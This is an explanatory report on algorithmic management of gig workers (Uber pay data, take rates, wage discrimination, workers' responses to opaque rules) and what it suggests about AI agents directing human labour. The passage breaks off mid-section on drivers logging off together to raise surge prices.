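# What algorithmic management of gig workers predicts about AI agents directing human labor

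## What is algorithmic management, and how is an AI agent a different kind of boss?

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do a manager's work, such as assigning and pricing jobs, monitoring and rating workers, and rewarding or dismissing them. It became familiar through platforms such as Uber, Deliveroo and Upwork, companies whose apps or websites connect workers with customers and set the terms of the work. Most platform workers are formally independent contractors who take one job (a "gig") at a time. An app takes the place of an ordinary supervisor, showing them where to go and what they will earn, and sometimes locking them out of their accounts.

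In 2026 a different sort of software began to hire and direct people. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal and a set of tools from someone and chooses its own steps toward the goal. One has managed staff in a San Francisco shop, and others hire people online for errands. Research on such arrangements is thin. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a long analysis of AI agents inside organisations, leaves to future work the study of workplaces where people and agents delegate to each other. But researchers have studied gig workers for more than a decade, so those workers' experience is the obvious place to look for predictions.

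### One ride in 2014

The term "algorithmic management" comes from *Working with Machines* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2015), which drew on interviews with 12 passengers and 21 Uber and Lyft drivers in 13 American cities, as well as driver forums and company blogs. Its definition covers both software that performs managerial functions and the "surrounding institutional devices" that support it, such as penalties and promotions. Those devices matter because a matching program starts to manage drivers only when the company behind it closes the accounts of those who ignore it.

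Under the rules of the time, a driver who switched the app to driver mode saw a map with shaded areas where fares had gone up because passengers outnumbered drivers. The shading was meant to draw drivers in, much as a shop manager moves staff to a busy till. When a passenger asked for a ride, the software picked a driver, usually the closest, though ratings and time logged in could also count. The driver's phone showed the passenger's name, picture, rating and location, and a 15-second countdown. The driver could decline only by letting the countdown run out.

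The software also sets the fare, a standard rate that rises with demand. The driver kept 80 percent of the fare, and the company's share, called the take rate, was 20 percent. At the end of the trip, the driver and passenger rate each other out of five stars. The software averages the driver's stars and updates the driver's acceptance rate, the share of ride requests the driver accepts. A high acceptance rate could qualify a driver for guaranteed hourly pay during a promotion. Low numbers could lead to a review or to immediate deactivation, in which the driver's account is closed, effectively a dismissal. A few human managers in each city could oversee hundreds or thousands of drivers this way.

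Most of the drivers had no major objection to how the software assigned rides. One who also drove a taxi objected because he missed being able to see every waiting request and choose among them, as the taxi dispatch system allowed.

### Six things the software does

Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020), in *Algorithms at Work*, reviewed the research that followed and organized it using Richard Edwards's 1979 argument that employers control work by directing it, evaluating it and disciplining workers. They found that algorithms do each of these in two ways, and called the six methods the "6 Rs".

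Software directs people by restricting and recommending. Restricting means showing only some information and allowing only some actions. Uber's app hid the passenger's destination until the driver had accepted. Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, displayed a warning when a worker and a client typed words like "Skype" or "phone" to each other, because the company did not want them dealing directly. Recommending steers a choice but leaves it formally open. Examples include the surge map and the message queue at Crisis Text Line, a charity that connects people in distress with volunteer counsellors. The charity's software moved messages containing "ibuprofen" up the queue because that word was 16 times more likely than "suicide" to predict a need for emergency help. Response times for high-risk texters fell from 120 seconds to 39.

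Algorithms evaluate workers by recording and rating them. Recording means collecting detailed data, often in real time, such as a lorry's speed, braking and idling, or the seconds a warehouse worker spends searching a bin. UPS estimated that saving each driver one minute a day could be worth almost $15 million. Rating turns these records, and customers' opinions, into a score. Care.com, a site for finding carers, gave a "CarePro" label to carers who kept a high star rating and answered 75 percent of messages within 24 hours, and displayed their profiles more prominently.

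Employers use algorithms to discipline workers by replacing or rewarding them. Replacing means deactivating workers and quickly recruiting others. Upwork, for example, closed the accounts of freelancers who repeatedly bid for projects and lost. Rewarding means immediately giving workers who comply more work, better pay or more flexible hours. Rewards can also be presented as a game. One employer scored its sales staff in a basketball game, with a warm lead as a layup and a cold call as a jump shot.

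None of these aims is new. Assembly lines set the pace of work a century ago, and personnel departments wrote rules and appraisals. Kellogg and colleagues argue that algorithms collect more data from more parties, respond faster and are harder to see into. They work within labour process theory, which starts from conflict between employers and workers, and as one would expect, they find a lot of control. But they also report cases that don't fit this pattern. Amazon Mechanical Turk and CloudFactory offered similar piecework online. Mechanical Turk left workers competing for tasks and constantly on call, while CloudFactory metered the work like an assembly line and let people choose their hours more freely. A good part of workers' experience therefore depends on how a company chooses to set up the software.

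Algorithmic management has also spread to ordinary firms, enough for the OECD to survey employers about it. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers who used AI systems, five of them under scheduling or decision-support software that had taken on a manager's role. Workers had to explain departing from the software's output, but not following it. A recruiting director said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." Five people is a very small sample, but the case is useful because the software was so ordinary. It became a boss without needing goals or plans, because the organisation treated its output as the default.

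### Three ideas from economics

Information asymmetry means that one side of a deal knows things that matter to the other side and does not share them. A ride-hailing company knows the destination, the number of drivers nearby and each driver's record, while the driver is told only the pick-up point and has 15 seconds to decide. Kellogg and colleagues argue that employers create such gaps on purpose, because workers who cannot see how the gains are split will find it hard to dispute the split. Lee and colleagues offered other reasons in 2015. The algorithm may be a trade secret, and drivers who knew how it worked might change their behaviour to suit what it measures.

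Economists call the party who wants something done the principal, and the party who does it for them the agent. The agent has their own interests, and the principal cannot watch everything. Drivers may dawdle if they are paid by the hour, for example, or speed if they are paid by the trip. The principal can monitor the agent, which costs money, or pay by results, which depend partly on luck. A passenger who is late for a flight may give a good driver a poor rating. Much of the appeal of algorithmic management is that it makes monitoring cheap.

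The term "agent" is confusing here because in economics it means the worker, while the AI agent in question is the boss. The AI is also an agent in the economist's sense, because it acts for a principal, the person or organisation that deployed it. It therefore sits between its deployer and the workers, and its conduct can drift from what the deployer wanted, just as a hired manager's can drift from what the owner wanted.

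The remaining idea is monopsony, economists' term for an employer's power to set wages. Employers have this power because workers don't all leave when pay falls a cent below the going rate, as they would in the simplest model of a labour market. Workers have car loans, they cannot take their ratings to a rival app, and they may not know what the rival pays. In the textbook version, the most profitable wage depends on how many workers a pay cut would drive away. If a 1 percent cut would drive away 4 percent of the workforce, that wage is four fifths of what one more worker brings in. If the same cut would drive away only 1 percent, it is half of what one more worker brings in.

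That calculation assumes that every worker gets the same wage, but software can set a different wage for each one. Suppose the lowest pay that five drivers would accept for the same kind of trip, known as their reservation wages, is $6, $7, $8, $9 and $10. A company that needs all five and offers them the same pay has to offer $10 each, or $50 in total. A company that can infer each driver's reservation wage from past behaviour can offer exactly that amount and spend $40, so the drivers together earn $10 less. Dynamic pay, which a model sets job by job with no published rate per mile or minute, makes this possible, though that doesn't prove that a given company does it. The example also shows how the three ideas are connected, because the company uses its knowledge about its workers to pay them less.

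### What an AI agent adds

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI agents as systems that use tools such as memory, a web browser and control of a computer to pursue goals, which users often state in ordinary language. An agent is built around an AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT, which plans, acts and plans again in a loop. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) distinguishes agents from older software by their lack of "pre-defined behavioral scripts."

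*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 products, applies a stricter test. To be included, a system had to make consequential decisions with little oversight, break a high-level objective such as "make money" into smaller ones, change things in the world instead of just conversing, and handle vague instructions across different tasks. The index uses verbs like "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computation, implying nothing about intentions or consciousness, and this report uses them the same way.

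*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) describes what an AI manager would do. A person supplies a goal, such as an updated quarterly report for a client. The "manager agent" splits it into tasks, works out which depend on which, and assigns each to a human or an AI worker. It can inspect the work, message the workers, add or remove tasks, and redo the plan when something fails. The person keeps control of the broad objectives, while the software manages the work minute by minute.

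This was a research proposal with simulations, and nobody worked under it. GPT-5, the model behind the manager, struggled across 20 simulated projects to finish the work, respect the constraints and be quick at the same time, though much stronger models have come out since. The proposal's formal model is less dated. It treats the project as a game in which the manager and each worker have their own rewards and their own partial view. The manager sees the map of tasks and the chat history, while a worker may see only their own tasks, messages and output, so the design includes information asymmetry even if nobody plans to exploit it.

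| | A platform's algorithm | An AI agent as boss |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | The platform's managers and engineers, in advance | The deployer gives a goal and some limits; the AI agent works out the rest |
| Whether it can make new ones | It can adjust prices, matches and rankings; a new kind of rule needs new code | Yes, within its permissions: a new rota, say, or a bonus scheme that nobody specified |
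| How it communicates | Fixed screens, alerts, maps and scores | Ordinary language, in both directions |
| What it remembers | Structured records: trips, locations, ratings | Also conversations, documents and its own notes, as far as its memory tools keep them |
| What it is told to achieve | Measures in the code, such as fast matching | A goal in a sentence, possibly as broad as "make money" |
| Who stands behind it | Mainly one company | Several, from the model's developer to the deployer |

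Algorithmic management and AI agents differ in degree. Platforms have used machine learning for years, and a model that learns from data may set a price that no person chose. But that model only sets prices, and it cannot write a new policy on breaks or message a driver to ask for a favour unless somebody has built that action in.

AI agents vary widely in autonomy. Staufer and colleagues grade it on five levels, from a user who directs everything to a user who only watches. They placed browser-based products at the top two levels. Once running, some business products start work when an email arrives and finish it without human involvement. An AI agent that needs a person's approval for every hire and shift is closer to an assistant who drafts proposals than to a boss.

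AI agents depart most from the old definitions of algorithmic management in their use of language. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a study of gig work in India, lists five features that typically define algorithmic management: continuous monitoring, ongoing assessment, automatic implementation of decisions, dealing with a system instead of a human, and low transparency. An AI agent could easily have the first four. Whether it would have low transparency is less clear, because a worker can ask it for its reasons and get an answer in full sentences, though that answer may not be a true account of how the software reached its decision.

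### Who stands between the developer and the worker

When an AI agent hires someone through an online marketplace, the parties line up roughly like this:

Model developer → agent builder → deployer → AI agent → marketplace → worker

The developer trains the underlying model. Nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues catalogued use OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. The builder adds tools, memory and standing instructions. The deployer supplies the goal, and usually the money. The marketplace lists the job, handles the hiring and sets its own terms, so a worker may answer to an AI agent and a platform's algorithm at the same time. The chain can be shorter, since a shop with its own staff needs no marketplace, and OpenAI both trains its models and builds agents on them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act already divides duties among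 the first three parties: model providers, system providers and deployers.

In the 2014 ride, one company wrote the matching rules, set the fare and closed the accounts. A driver with a complaint knew where to send it, though often no reply came. In the longer chain, each party controls only part of the process. HubSpot, a business software company, lets customers assemble AI agents from templates. According to Staufer and colleagues, the builder cannot foresee every use and the customer cannot inspect how the model works. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper on AI agents that hire people for physical tasks, predicts that responsibility will become diffuse as assignments pass from user to AI agent to worker. The worker may not even know that the chain exists. For 21 of the 30 products in the index, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling users or third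 parties, by default, that they are dealing with an AI.

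## What are gig workers not told, and what does it cost them?

In 2015, Uber drivers could not see a ride's destination or what it would pay before accepting it. Rosenblat and Stark (2016), in *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, studied what this meant for drivers through long interviews with seven of them and about 1,350 posts and other items, collected over nine months, mostly from five online forums. Rosenblat and Stark acknowledge that people who post on forums may have stronger opinions than people who don't, so the study is better evidence of how the app worked than of how many drivers minded.

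Jason, who drove an SUV in Raleigh, North Carolina, complained of driving "15 minutes to drive someone half a mile." A trip that short could earn only the minimum fare, which was $5 in Savannah, Georgia. Uber deducted a $1 fee and at least a fifth of the remaining $4, leaving the driver at most $3.20 to cover petrol, wear on the car and the unpaid drive to the pick-up. Drivers who cancelled too many unprofitable trips risked deactivation. Hiding the destination protects some passengers by preventing drivers from refusing rides because of the neighbourhood, but drivers bear the whole cost.

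The surge map was unreliable too. Extra pay depended on where the passenger was, so a driver who headed into an area marked at 3.5 times the normal fare could get a request from a neighbouring area at 1.5 times. Sometimes so many drivers turned up that the surge vanished. Uber also messaged drivers to say that demand was high or soon would be. The wording was much the same whether Uber had measured current demand or was guessing about the weekend. One driver asked why Uber had promised the biggest night of the year when there was hardly any business. A support agent answered that forecasts based on past years would never be completely accurate. A driver who acts on a bad forecast loses petrol money and time, while Uber gets more cars on the road whether or not the forecast is right.

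Until dynamic pay began, drivers at least knew the rates. In Austin that September, a passenger paid $1.10 a mile and 18 cents a minute, so a driver could subtract Uber's commission and check the payment against the trip.

### How the fare came apart from the pay

Under the old system, Uber took a fixed commission, so the driver's pay rose and fell with the passenger's fare. In an example from Slee (2024), *Some questions about Uber's “upfront” pricing*, a six-mile, 18-minute trip at $1 a mile and 20 cents a minute costs $9.60, and the driver keeps $7.20 after a 25 percent commission. If Uber raises the fare to $12, the driver's pay automatically rises to $9. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* that the fixed commission gave drivers a stake in high fares and forced Uber to be open about its own cut.

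Uber separated drivers' pay from passengers' fares in stages. Morris (2017), in *Uber's New Fare System Raises Its Cut While Angering Drivers*, reported that the company had acknowledged in an email that drivers' pay in 14 large markets no longer followed directly from what passengers paid. A model set the passenger's price, while drivers were still paid by the mile and minute. The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) described "Upfront Fares", a system Uber had introduced in several American cities, in which an algorithm calculated drivers' pay from "several factors" that Uber did not fully list. Uber brought the system to Britain in 2023 and Ontario in 2024.

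Upfront pricing shows drivers an offer for the whole trip before they accept it, which deals with much of Jason's complaint. An Uber spokesperson reasonably says in the San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers Protest Uber's Black Box Fare System* that this lets drivers "decide what's worth their time." But drivers lost the published rate and any view of the passenger's price. In Britain, Uber took fares out of the weekly earnings reports and banned drivers from asking passengers what they had paid. A driver offered £9 can decide whether the trip is worth it, but can't check the offer against a published rate or tell whether the passenger paid £12 or £20.

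Chicago publishes data on ride-hailing trips, and Slee used a sample to measure how far passenger fares departed from a formula based on time and distance. The average fare rose from $11.40 in 2019 and 2020 to $17.50 from 2021 onwards, although trips were only 7 percent longer. The typical gap between an actual fare and the best-fitting formula grew from about $3.60 to $8.50, proportionally more than the fare. Slee blames the new pricing for the increase. The timing fits, but 2021 was also the year that passengers came back after the pandemic lockdowns. The Chicago data also don't include drivers' pay.

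### The records of 258 British drivers

Binns and colleagues used data protection law to see both what Uber passengers paid and what drivers received. The law in Britain and the EU lets people ask a company for the data it holds on them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns for gig workers, made such requests for 258 Uber drivers who had signed up. Each driver's reply ran to 40 or more files, with no number linking payments to trips, so the researchers matched them by timestamp. The resulting dataset covers over 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024. Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and in the rest of the country by that summer.

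How much a driver earns per hour depends on which hours are counted. Uber counts the time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger. An employment tribunal, in a ruling that the UK Supreme Court upheld in 2021, counted all the time a driver is logged in and available. By the tribunal's measure, average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, fell 14 percent, from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. By Uber's measure, it fell 3 percent, from £37.01 to £35.91. All four figures are before deducting petrol, insurance and the cost of the car.

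Comparing the two pairs of figures roughly shows why pay per logged-in hour fell. It was 60 percent of pay per working hour before the change and 53 percent after it, so drivers were spending a smaller share of their time on jobs. Based on these averages, about four fifths of the fall came from extra waiting and one fifth from lower pay while working. The number of drivers on the road therefore seems to have mattered more than any cut the algorithm made to the price of each trip. In the researchers' workshop with 15 drivers, several blamed a recruitment drive, and one remarked that it costs Uber nothing to have everybody out at once. In most months since 2023, the drivers in the study spent longer waiting for a job than they did with a passenger in the car.

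Uber's average share of the fare stayed at 25 percent, as the company had said. But the median rose to 29 percent, and on some trips Uber kept more than half. (The University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber's algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse* (2025), a press summary, gives the rise from 25 to 29 percent without saying that it is a median.) On other trips Uber paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Uber took the large percentages on the expensive trips, which an average of percentages doesn't show. If Uber takes 10 percent of a £10 fare and 40 percent of a £40 fare, its average take rate is still 25 percent, but it keeps £17 of the £50 instead of the £12.50 it would keep at a flat 25 percent. Binns and colleagues found that as fares went up, drivers earned less per minute.

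They also calculated how much Uber had left, after paying the driver, from each hour a driver spent on a trip. This rose from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024, a gain of £3.23. That gain is not directly comparable to the £3.14 that drivers lost per hour, because it is measured per hour on a trip, while the drivers' loss is measured per logged-in hour, and the two figures start from different periods. The earlier period for Uber's share includes the pandemic because a change in Uber's records left the researchers without usable fares for the year before dynamic pricing. Uber also has to pay for its staff and overheads out of the £11.70.

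Of the 114 drivers who worked throughout the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterward and 21 earned more. The group's average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07. Binns and colleagues call this a larger drop than in the full sample, but by their own figures it is smaller (8 percent against 14), so it would be unwise to rely on that comparison. The drivers who gained and those who lost had earned similar amounts before the change, and they did not clearly differ in hours or experience.

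The finding on predictability is less certain than the rest. Binns and colleagues trained statistical models on one year's trips, using more than 60 variables such as distance and time of day, and tested whether they could predict pay in a later year. A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. Models trained on 2021 scored 0.84 on 2022, but models trained on 2022 scored minus 54 on 2023, which the researchers took as a sign that drivers' knowledge had lost its value. It seems more likely that a few variables threw the model off than that pay became chaotic. Models trained on 2017 or 2019 scored 0.83 on 2024, which is hard to reconcile with a complete change in how pay was set. A model trained on 2023 scored 0.89 on 2024, so pay under the new system follows patterns that a person with data on a million trips could learn, but a driver has data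 only on their own trips.

Uber said it did not recognise the figures, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025). It said that British drivers had earned over £1 billion between January and March 2025, more than in the same period of 2024, and that they get a weekly summary of how fares were split. The total is a poor measure of hourly pay, because it rises whenever there are more drivers or trips. The weekly summary, which Uber introduced around the end of 2024, is an improvement, but it doesn't break fares down by trip.

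The sample is more open to criticism. Uber has about 100,000 drivers in Britain, and the 258 in the study volunteered through a campaign, quite possibly because they already had a grievance. A grievance can't alter Uber's own payment records, and self-selection probably affects the level of pay in the study more than the change over time. But it could also distort the change if drivers whose pay had recently dropped were keener to join. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing from everything else that changed in 2023, including passenger demand and the number of drivers, and Binns and colleagues don't claim that theirs does.

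### What does Uber keep in America?

American researchers have had to obtain fare data in other ways, and their results disagree. For *FairFare*, Calacci, Rao and colleagues (2025) built a tool with a Colorado drivers' union. They planned to have passengers scan a code in the car and enter what they had paid, but union members warned that a passenger's complaint about this could get a driver deactivated. Instead, drivers let a payroll-data service copy their Uber records, which covered 76,625 rides by 45 drivers between 2017 and 2024. The overall take rate was 30 percent. It peaked at around 44 percent in 2021 and 2022 and fell to about 24 percent by 2024.

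*Unpacking Uber and Lyft's Take Rates* (2025), from the American workers' rights group NELP, cites a contrary analysis by Len Sherman of Columbia Business School. In Sherman's data, Uber's share rose from about 32 percent when upfront pricing began to 42 percent at the end of 2024. His next analysis, summarised in The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*, covered about 50,000 trips over nine years. Uber kept more than half of the fare on some of those trips, but they all came from three drivers, in Dallas, Miami and Tampa.

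Some of the disagreement may come from small samples and different places, and some from how Uber's take is calculated. In the Colorado data, the average passenger paid $24.71 and the average driver received $13.60 before tips. Calacci and colleagues count only the $7.44 platform fee as Uber's take, leaving out items such as taxes and tolls. Counting all the money that didn't reach the driver would give between 38 and 45 percent for the same rides, depending on whether the price includes tips. Calacci and colleagues also dropped rides on which Uber lost money, which raises their figure. Binns and colleagues kept such rides, so the 30 percent in Colorado and the 25 percent in Britain are not comparable.

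Pay can also rise while the take rate is rising. Gridwise's *Inside the Q2 2026 Rideshare Economy*, from a company that collects drivers' earnings data, puts average gross pay at a record $15.78 a trip, even though Uber's fee per trip had risen by 14 percent in a year, faster than its fares. But pay per trip leaves out waiting time, where most of the British loss occurred. Uber's fee also has to cover insurance, so not all of it is profit. Uber could settle much of this argument by publishing its take rate, which it did globally every quarter until 2025, according to NELP.

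Secrecy has not made drivers think well of Uber. Before they saw their own results, the Colorado drivers guessed that Uber took 55 percent of their fares. It actually took 33 percent, and they thought 21 percent would be fair. Their guess may have been high because some had heard from angry passengers what a ride cost, and those rides were presumably the expensive ones.

The most quoted American figure for what drivers live on is $5.12 an hour, from Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025). It is the median from a survey of 127 platform workers in Texas, and Human Rights Watch warns that it can't be generalised. It is much lower than the British figures partly because it subtracts expenses and the value of the benefits that an employer would normally provide. One interviewee, Alejandro G., who drove in Houston, made $20 in some hours and $2 in others, and stayed out until four or five in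 the morning to make another $50 or $60. Six of the seven platforms in the report, all except Amazon Flex, set pay with changing algorithms that workers can't inspect.

### Does each driver get a personal wage?

Dubal (2023) calls pay of this kind algorithmic wage discrimination. *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, which draws on several years of fieldwork with drivers who were organising, defines it as paying people different hourly wages for broadly similar work, using ever-changing formulas and detailed data on location, behaviour, supply and demand. The definition includes decisions about who gets which job, since these affect hourly earnings as much as the price does. Dubal compares the practice to price discrimination, in which a seller charges each customer as much as that customer seems willing to pay. With wages, a company could perhaps pay each worker as little as that worker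 would accept.

Dubal's definition covers even an ordinary surge bonus, because two drivers who make similar trips an hour apart earn different amounts. Nobody disputes that pay varies like this. But people often cite this variation as evidence for a much stronger claim, that the software estimates what a particular driver would accept and offers that driver no more.

WFDD (2023) reported that two brothers who drove for Uber opened the app in the same room and saw nearly identical jobs, with slightly better pay for one of them. They could only guess why. Drivers in Ontario collected screenshots of their offers, and the Rideshare Drivers Association of Ontario's *AI-Driven Pricing and Pay is Bad for Drivers and Customers* (2024) warns that two drivers may get different offers for the same trip. Consumer Reports compared what passengers paid on 30 routes and found a median gap of 42 percent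 between the highest and lowest price groups. These cases make it hard to believe that everybody gets the same price, but a random experiment by the company would produce the same results, and so would a few seconds' difference in timing or, for passengers, a discount code.

The best evidence for personalized pay is a remark Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, made to investors in February 2024. He spoke of targeting trips at drivers according to their preferences and "behavioral patterns," and of "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver." Computer Weekly's *Uber CEO denies pricing algorithm uses ‘behavioural patterns’* treats the remark as an admission and also reports his denial. He may have meant only that the software chooses which trips to show each driver. That would still affect pay, because a driver who has often accepted low-paying trips could keep being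 offered them, and Dubal's definition would cover it.

Two of the British results count mildly against a strong version of the claim. If Uber paid compliant drivers less, drivers who accept nearly every job should have done worst, but the drivers whose pay held up had somewhat higher acceptance rates. However, accepting more jobs also means less waiting, which could hide a penalty. Binns and colleagues could also predict pay within 2023 or 2024 about as well as in earlier years, mostly from facts about the trip. This suggests that facts about the driver have a limited effect on pay, although Uber could easily have paid some drivers a pound less on occasional trips without changing this result.

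A platform can also push pay towards drivers' reservation wages, the least they will accept, without using personal data. Sherman has written that Uber now has to pay only the minimum that "any driver" will accept for a trip. To find that minimum, a company can start with a low offer and raise it until a driver accepts, as in an auction. If many idle drivers are nearby, one will usually accept while the offer is still low. To show that a platform sets personal wages, a researcher would have to repeatedly arrange for drivers with different histories to be offered the same trip at the same moment, or see what data goes into the platform's pay model. Nobody outside the company has published either kind of evidence for Uber.

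### What a personal wage would do

When a platform can also choose how many drivers to hire, setting each driver's pay individually changes more than the wage bill. Suppose a platform has plenty of jobs, each worth $21 to it, and the least that five drivers would accept for one job is $8, $10, $12, $14 and $16. A driver's gain is their pay minus this minimum, called their reservation wage.

| Offer | Drivers who work | Platform earns | Drivers gain in total |
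|---|---|---|---|
| $8 to everyone | 1 | $13 | $0 |
| $10 to everyone | 2 | $22 | $2 |
| $12 to everyone | 3 | $27 | $6 |
| $14 to everyone | 4 | $28 | $12 |
| $16 to everyone | 5 | $25 | $20 |
| Each driver's own reservation wage | 5 | $45 | $0 |

If the platform has to offer everyone the same wage, it earns the most by offering $14. Four drivers work, the platform earns 4 × $7 = $28, and the drivers gain $6, $4, $2 and nothing. With a personal offer to each driver, all five work and the platform earns $45. Of the extra $17, $12 is pay the first four drivers would have received under the single wage. The other $5 is new value, because the fifth driver now does a job worth $21 that they were willing to do for $16.

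Personal pay gets the fifth driver work, so an economist who cared only about the total would prefer it. But only the platform gains from that work, not the driver.

A platform is unlikely to know exactly how little each driver would accept, but it can do well without that knowledge. Suppose it can tell only that two of the drivers are less choosy than the other three, perhaps from offers they have declined. Its best plan is then to offer those two $10 each and the other three $16 each. All five work, the platform earns $37, and the drivers together get $8 more than the least they would have accepted. The drivers who would have worked for $8 and $10 are each $4 worse off than under a single rate, while those who held out for $12 and $14 are each $2 better off. Crude personal pricing could therefore produce a mixture of many losers and a few winners, like the one in Britain, though plenty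 of other things could too. A ride-hailing app has to infer who will accept less from past behaviour, while an AI agent that hires people in conversation could also ask them what they would charge.

### The value of choosing one's hours

Drivers can, however, start and stop when they like, and many prize this. In a survey that Uber commissioned in 2015, which Rosenblat and Stark cite, 85 percent of drivers called flexibility a major reason for driving. *The Value of Flexible Work* (Chen, Chevalier and colleagues, 2019) estimates what this flexibility is worth to drivers, using Uber's records of when they worked and what they earned. The lowest pay a driver will accept changes from hour to hour. Someone might want $40 to drive when the children come out of school and $12 later that evening. The researchers estimated these changing minimums from the records and used them to predict what would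 happen under fixed shifts. They found that drivers gained more than twice as much from the flexible arrangement as they would from less flexible ones, and that they would cut their hours by more than two thirds if they had to work fixed hours at the same pay.

One of the authors worked for Uber, but the method is sensible and the effect is large. The result is good evidence against the claim that drivers would obviously be better off as shift workers on similar pay. It also partly explains why people keep driving for pay that looks poor on paper.

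It does much less to defend dynamic pay. Chen and colleagues measured drivers' gain as pay minus reservation wage, like the $12 in the example, and a personal wage would take that gain away. The more a driver values being able to log in at nine in the evening, the less a platform needs to offer them then. The study's data also come from years when Uber paid by published rates. Drivers could already choose their hours, so flexible hours do not depend on dynamic pay.

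Even in those years, some of the better pay came with conditions. Rosenblat and Stark describe hourly guarantees that Uber offered to selected drivers without disclosing how it selected them. To qualify, a driver typically had to be online for 50 minutes of every hour, complete at least one trip an hour and accept 90 percent of requests, which is close to working a shift. Choosing their own hours helps drivers most when they know which hours pay well, and they now have to work that out from their own trips.

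## How do workers respond to rules they cannot see?

Workers have tried to figure out platforms' rules since the apps first appeared. As early as 2015, Jakarta's motorcycle-taxi drivers were speculating about why some shifts were busier than others and whether accepting orders quickly would bring them more orders, according to The Jakarta Post's *Platform workers need more than algorithmic transparency* (2026). Many workers do whatever they believe the software rewards, such as keeping a clean car to earn five stars. Others game the software by changing their behaviour to suit what it measures without delivering what the measure stands for, as when a driver pesters passengers for five stars.

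### A score with a secret formula

Rahman (2021), in *The Invisible Cage*, studied a freelance platform that replaced a rating its workers understood with one they didn't. The study draws on more than three years of interviews, archival data and Rahman's own observations as a registered user. Under the old system, nearly every freelancer had close to five stars, so clients couldn't use the rating to tell them apart. Freelancers had also found the old ratings easy to game, Rahman explains in the Marxist Sociology Blog's *Opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers* (2021), so the platform introduced a new score and kept the formula secret.

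When a project ended, some freelancers' scores rose, some stayed the same, and some fell even though the freelancers could not detect anything that had gone wrong. One of the most successful freelancers compared the score to a school grade "based on criteria you didn't know about." Freelancers who thought they had worked out the formula struggled to confirm it, because the algorithm had since changed or seemed to work differently for other people. The platform offered no way to appeal.

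Some freelancers experimented with ways to raise their score, and others did less on the platform. Their response depended partly on whether they were high or low performers, but also on how much they relied on the platform for work and whether their score had fallen. Freelancers who relied on it and had lost points tried, for example, to persuade clients to deal with them directly, which could get their accounts suspended. Those who didn't rely on it looked for work elsewhere, but no other platform gave them the same access to clients.

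When everybody has five stars, the platform has a real problem and good freelancers lose out too. But the secret formula blocked honest improvement along with gaming, because a freelancer willing to work harder couldn't find out what kind of effort would count. The secrecy could also cost the platform money, since it earns nothing when a client and a freelancer leave to deal privately. Rahman studied only one platform, and interviews are better at showing the range of reactions than how common each one was.

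### Why many drivers like the work

Lindsey Cameron, a management professor at Wharton, drove part-time for Uber for three years and interviewed 63 ride-hailing drivers over five years. Many of them "really liked it," she told Knowledge at Wharton, though she had expected to find them miserable.

Cameron's paper *“Making Out” While Driving* takes its title from a sociological term for turning a job to your own advantage, sometimes at the employer's expense. Cameron found that drivers played two kinds of game. In the relational game, they tried to give passengers a good ride and earn a good review. One handed out water and snacks after a football match, and another calmed a suicidal passenger. They didn't report larger tips for this, but they checked their ratings constantly, even when they weren't working, and often showed Cameron the compliments on their phones during interviews. In the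 efficiency game, drivers tried to finish trips quickly at the best possible rate. They refused to carry luggage or stop at McDonald's, and they distrusted both passengers and the app.

Drivers in the relational game could see a score that changed with what they did. Those in the efficiency game couldn't track their progress accurately in the app, so they often built their own tracking tools, and some tried to manipulate the algorithm. This fits Rahman's findings quite well, because in both studies people resented the software most when they couldn't tell how they were doing. It could also be that suspicious people chose the efficiency game in the first place, but some drivers switched between the two games, so temperament can't fully explain the difference.

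Cameron also argues that drivers go along with the system because it keeps giving them small but real choices. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Is Algorithmic Management Too Controlling*, she explains that a driver might complete only a dozen rides in a shift but interact with the algorithm more than a hundred times. Many of those interactions involve a choice, such as whether to take a ride, move to a busier area or turn off the app. Cameron argues that these choices produce consent, by which she means enthusiastic compliance. Even drivers who try to game the app stay online, which is what the company wants. She calls the result a "good bad job," one that people find attractive and meaningful despite serious flaws in its structure. Cameron, Conzon and Lam (2025) add in *Selling the self* that platforms attract workers with stories of entrepreneurship that the workers' later experience often contradicts.

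Cameron's theory is hard to disprove because it counts both following the rules and breaking them as consent. Only quitting would then show refusal, and people who had quit were presumably less likely to be interviewed. Drivers also set limits that the company doesn't want. *‘Don't take a poo!'* reports that drivers in a large Canadian city nicknamed the carpool service UberPool "UberPoo" and avoided its rides despite the threat of penalties. Still, Cameron is right to take drivers' enjoyment seriously, and that enjoyment helps explain why secret rules don't automatically lead to revolt.

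### Logging off to raise the price

Drivers could turn Uber's surge pricing to their own advantage by making themselves scarce.

Suppose 50 passengers near an airport request rides while 50 drivers are online. The ratio of requests to drivers is 1.0, and there is no surge. If 20 drivers log off together, the ratio rises to 50 ÷ 30 = 1.67. If fares rose in proportion to this ratio, a $12 ride would cost $20, and a driver who kept 80 percent would earn $16 instead of $9.60. Uber's real formula is surely more complicated, but logging off together works as long as a shortage of drivers raises the price.

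The 20 drivers earn nothing while they are offline, so they have to log back in before the surge disappears. It may not last long:

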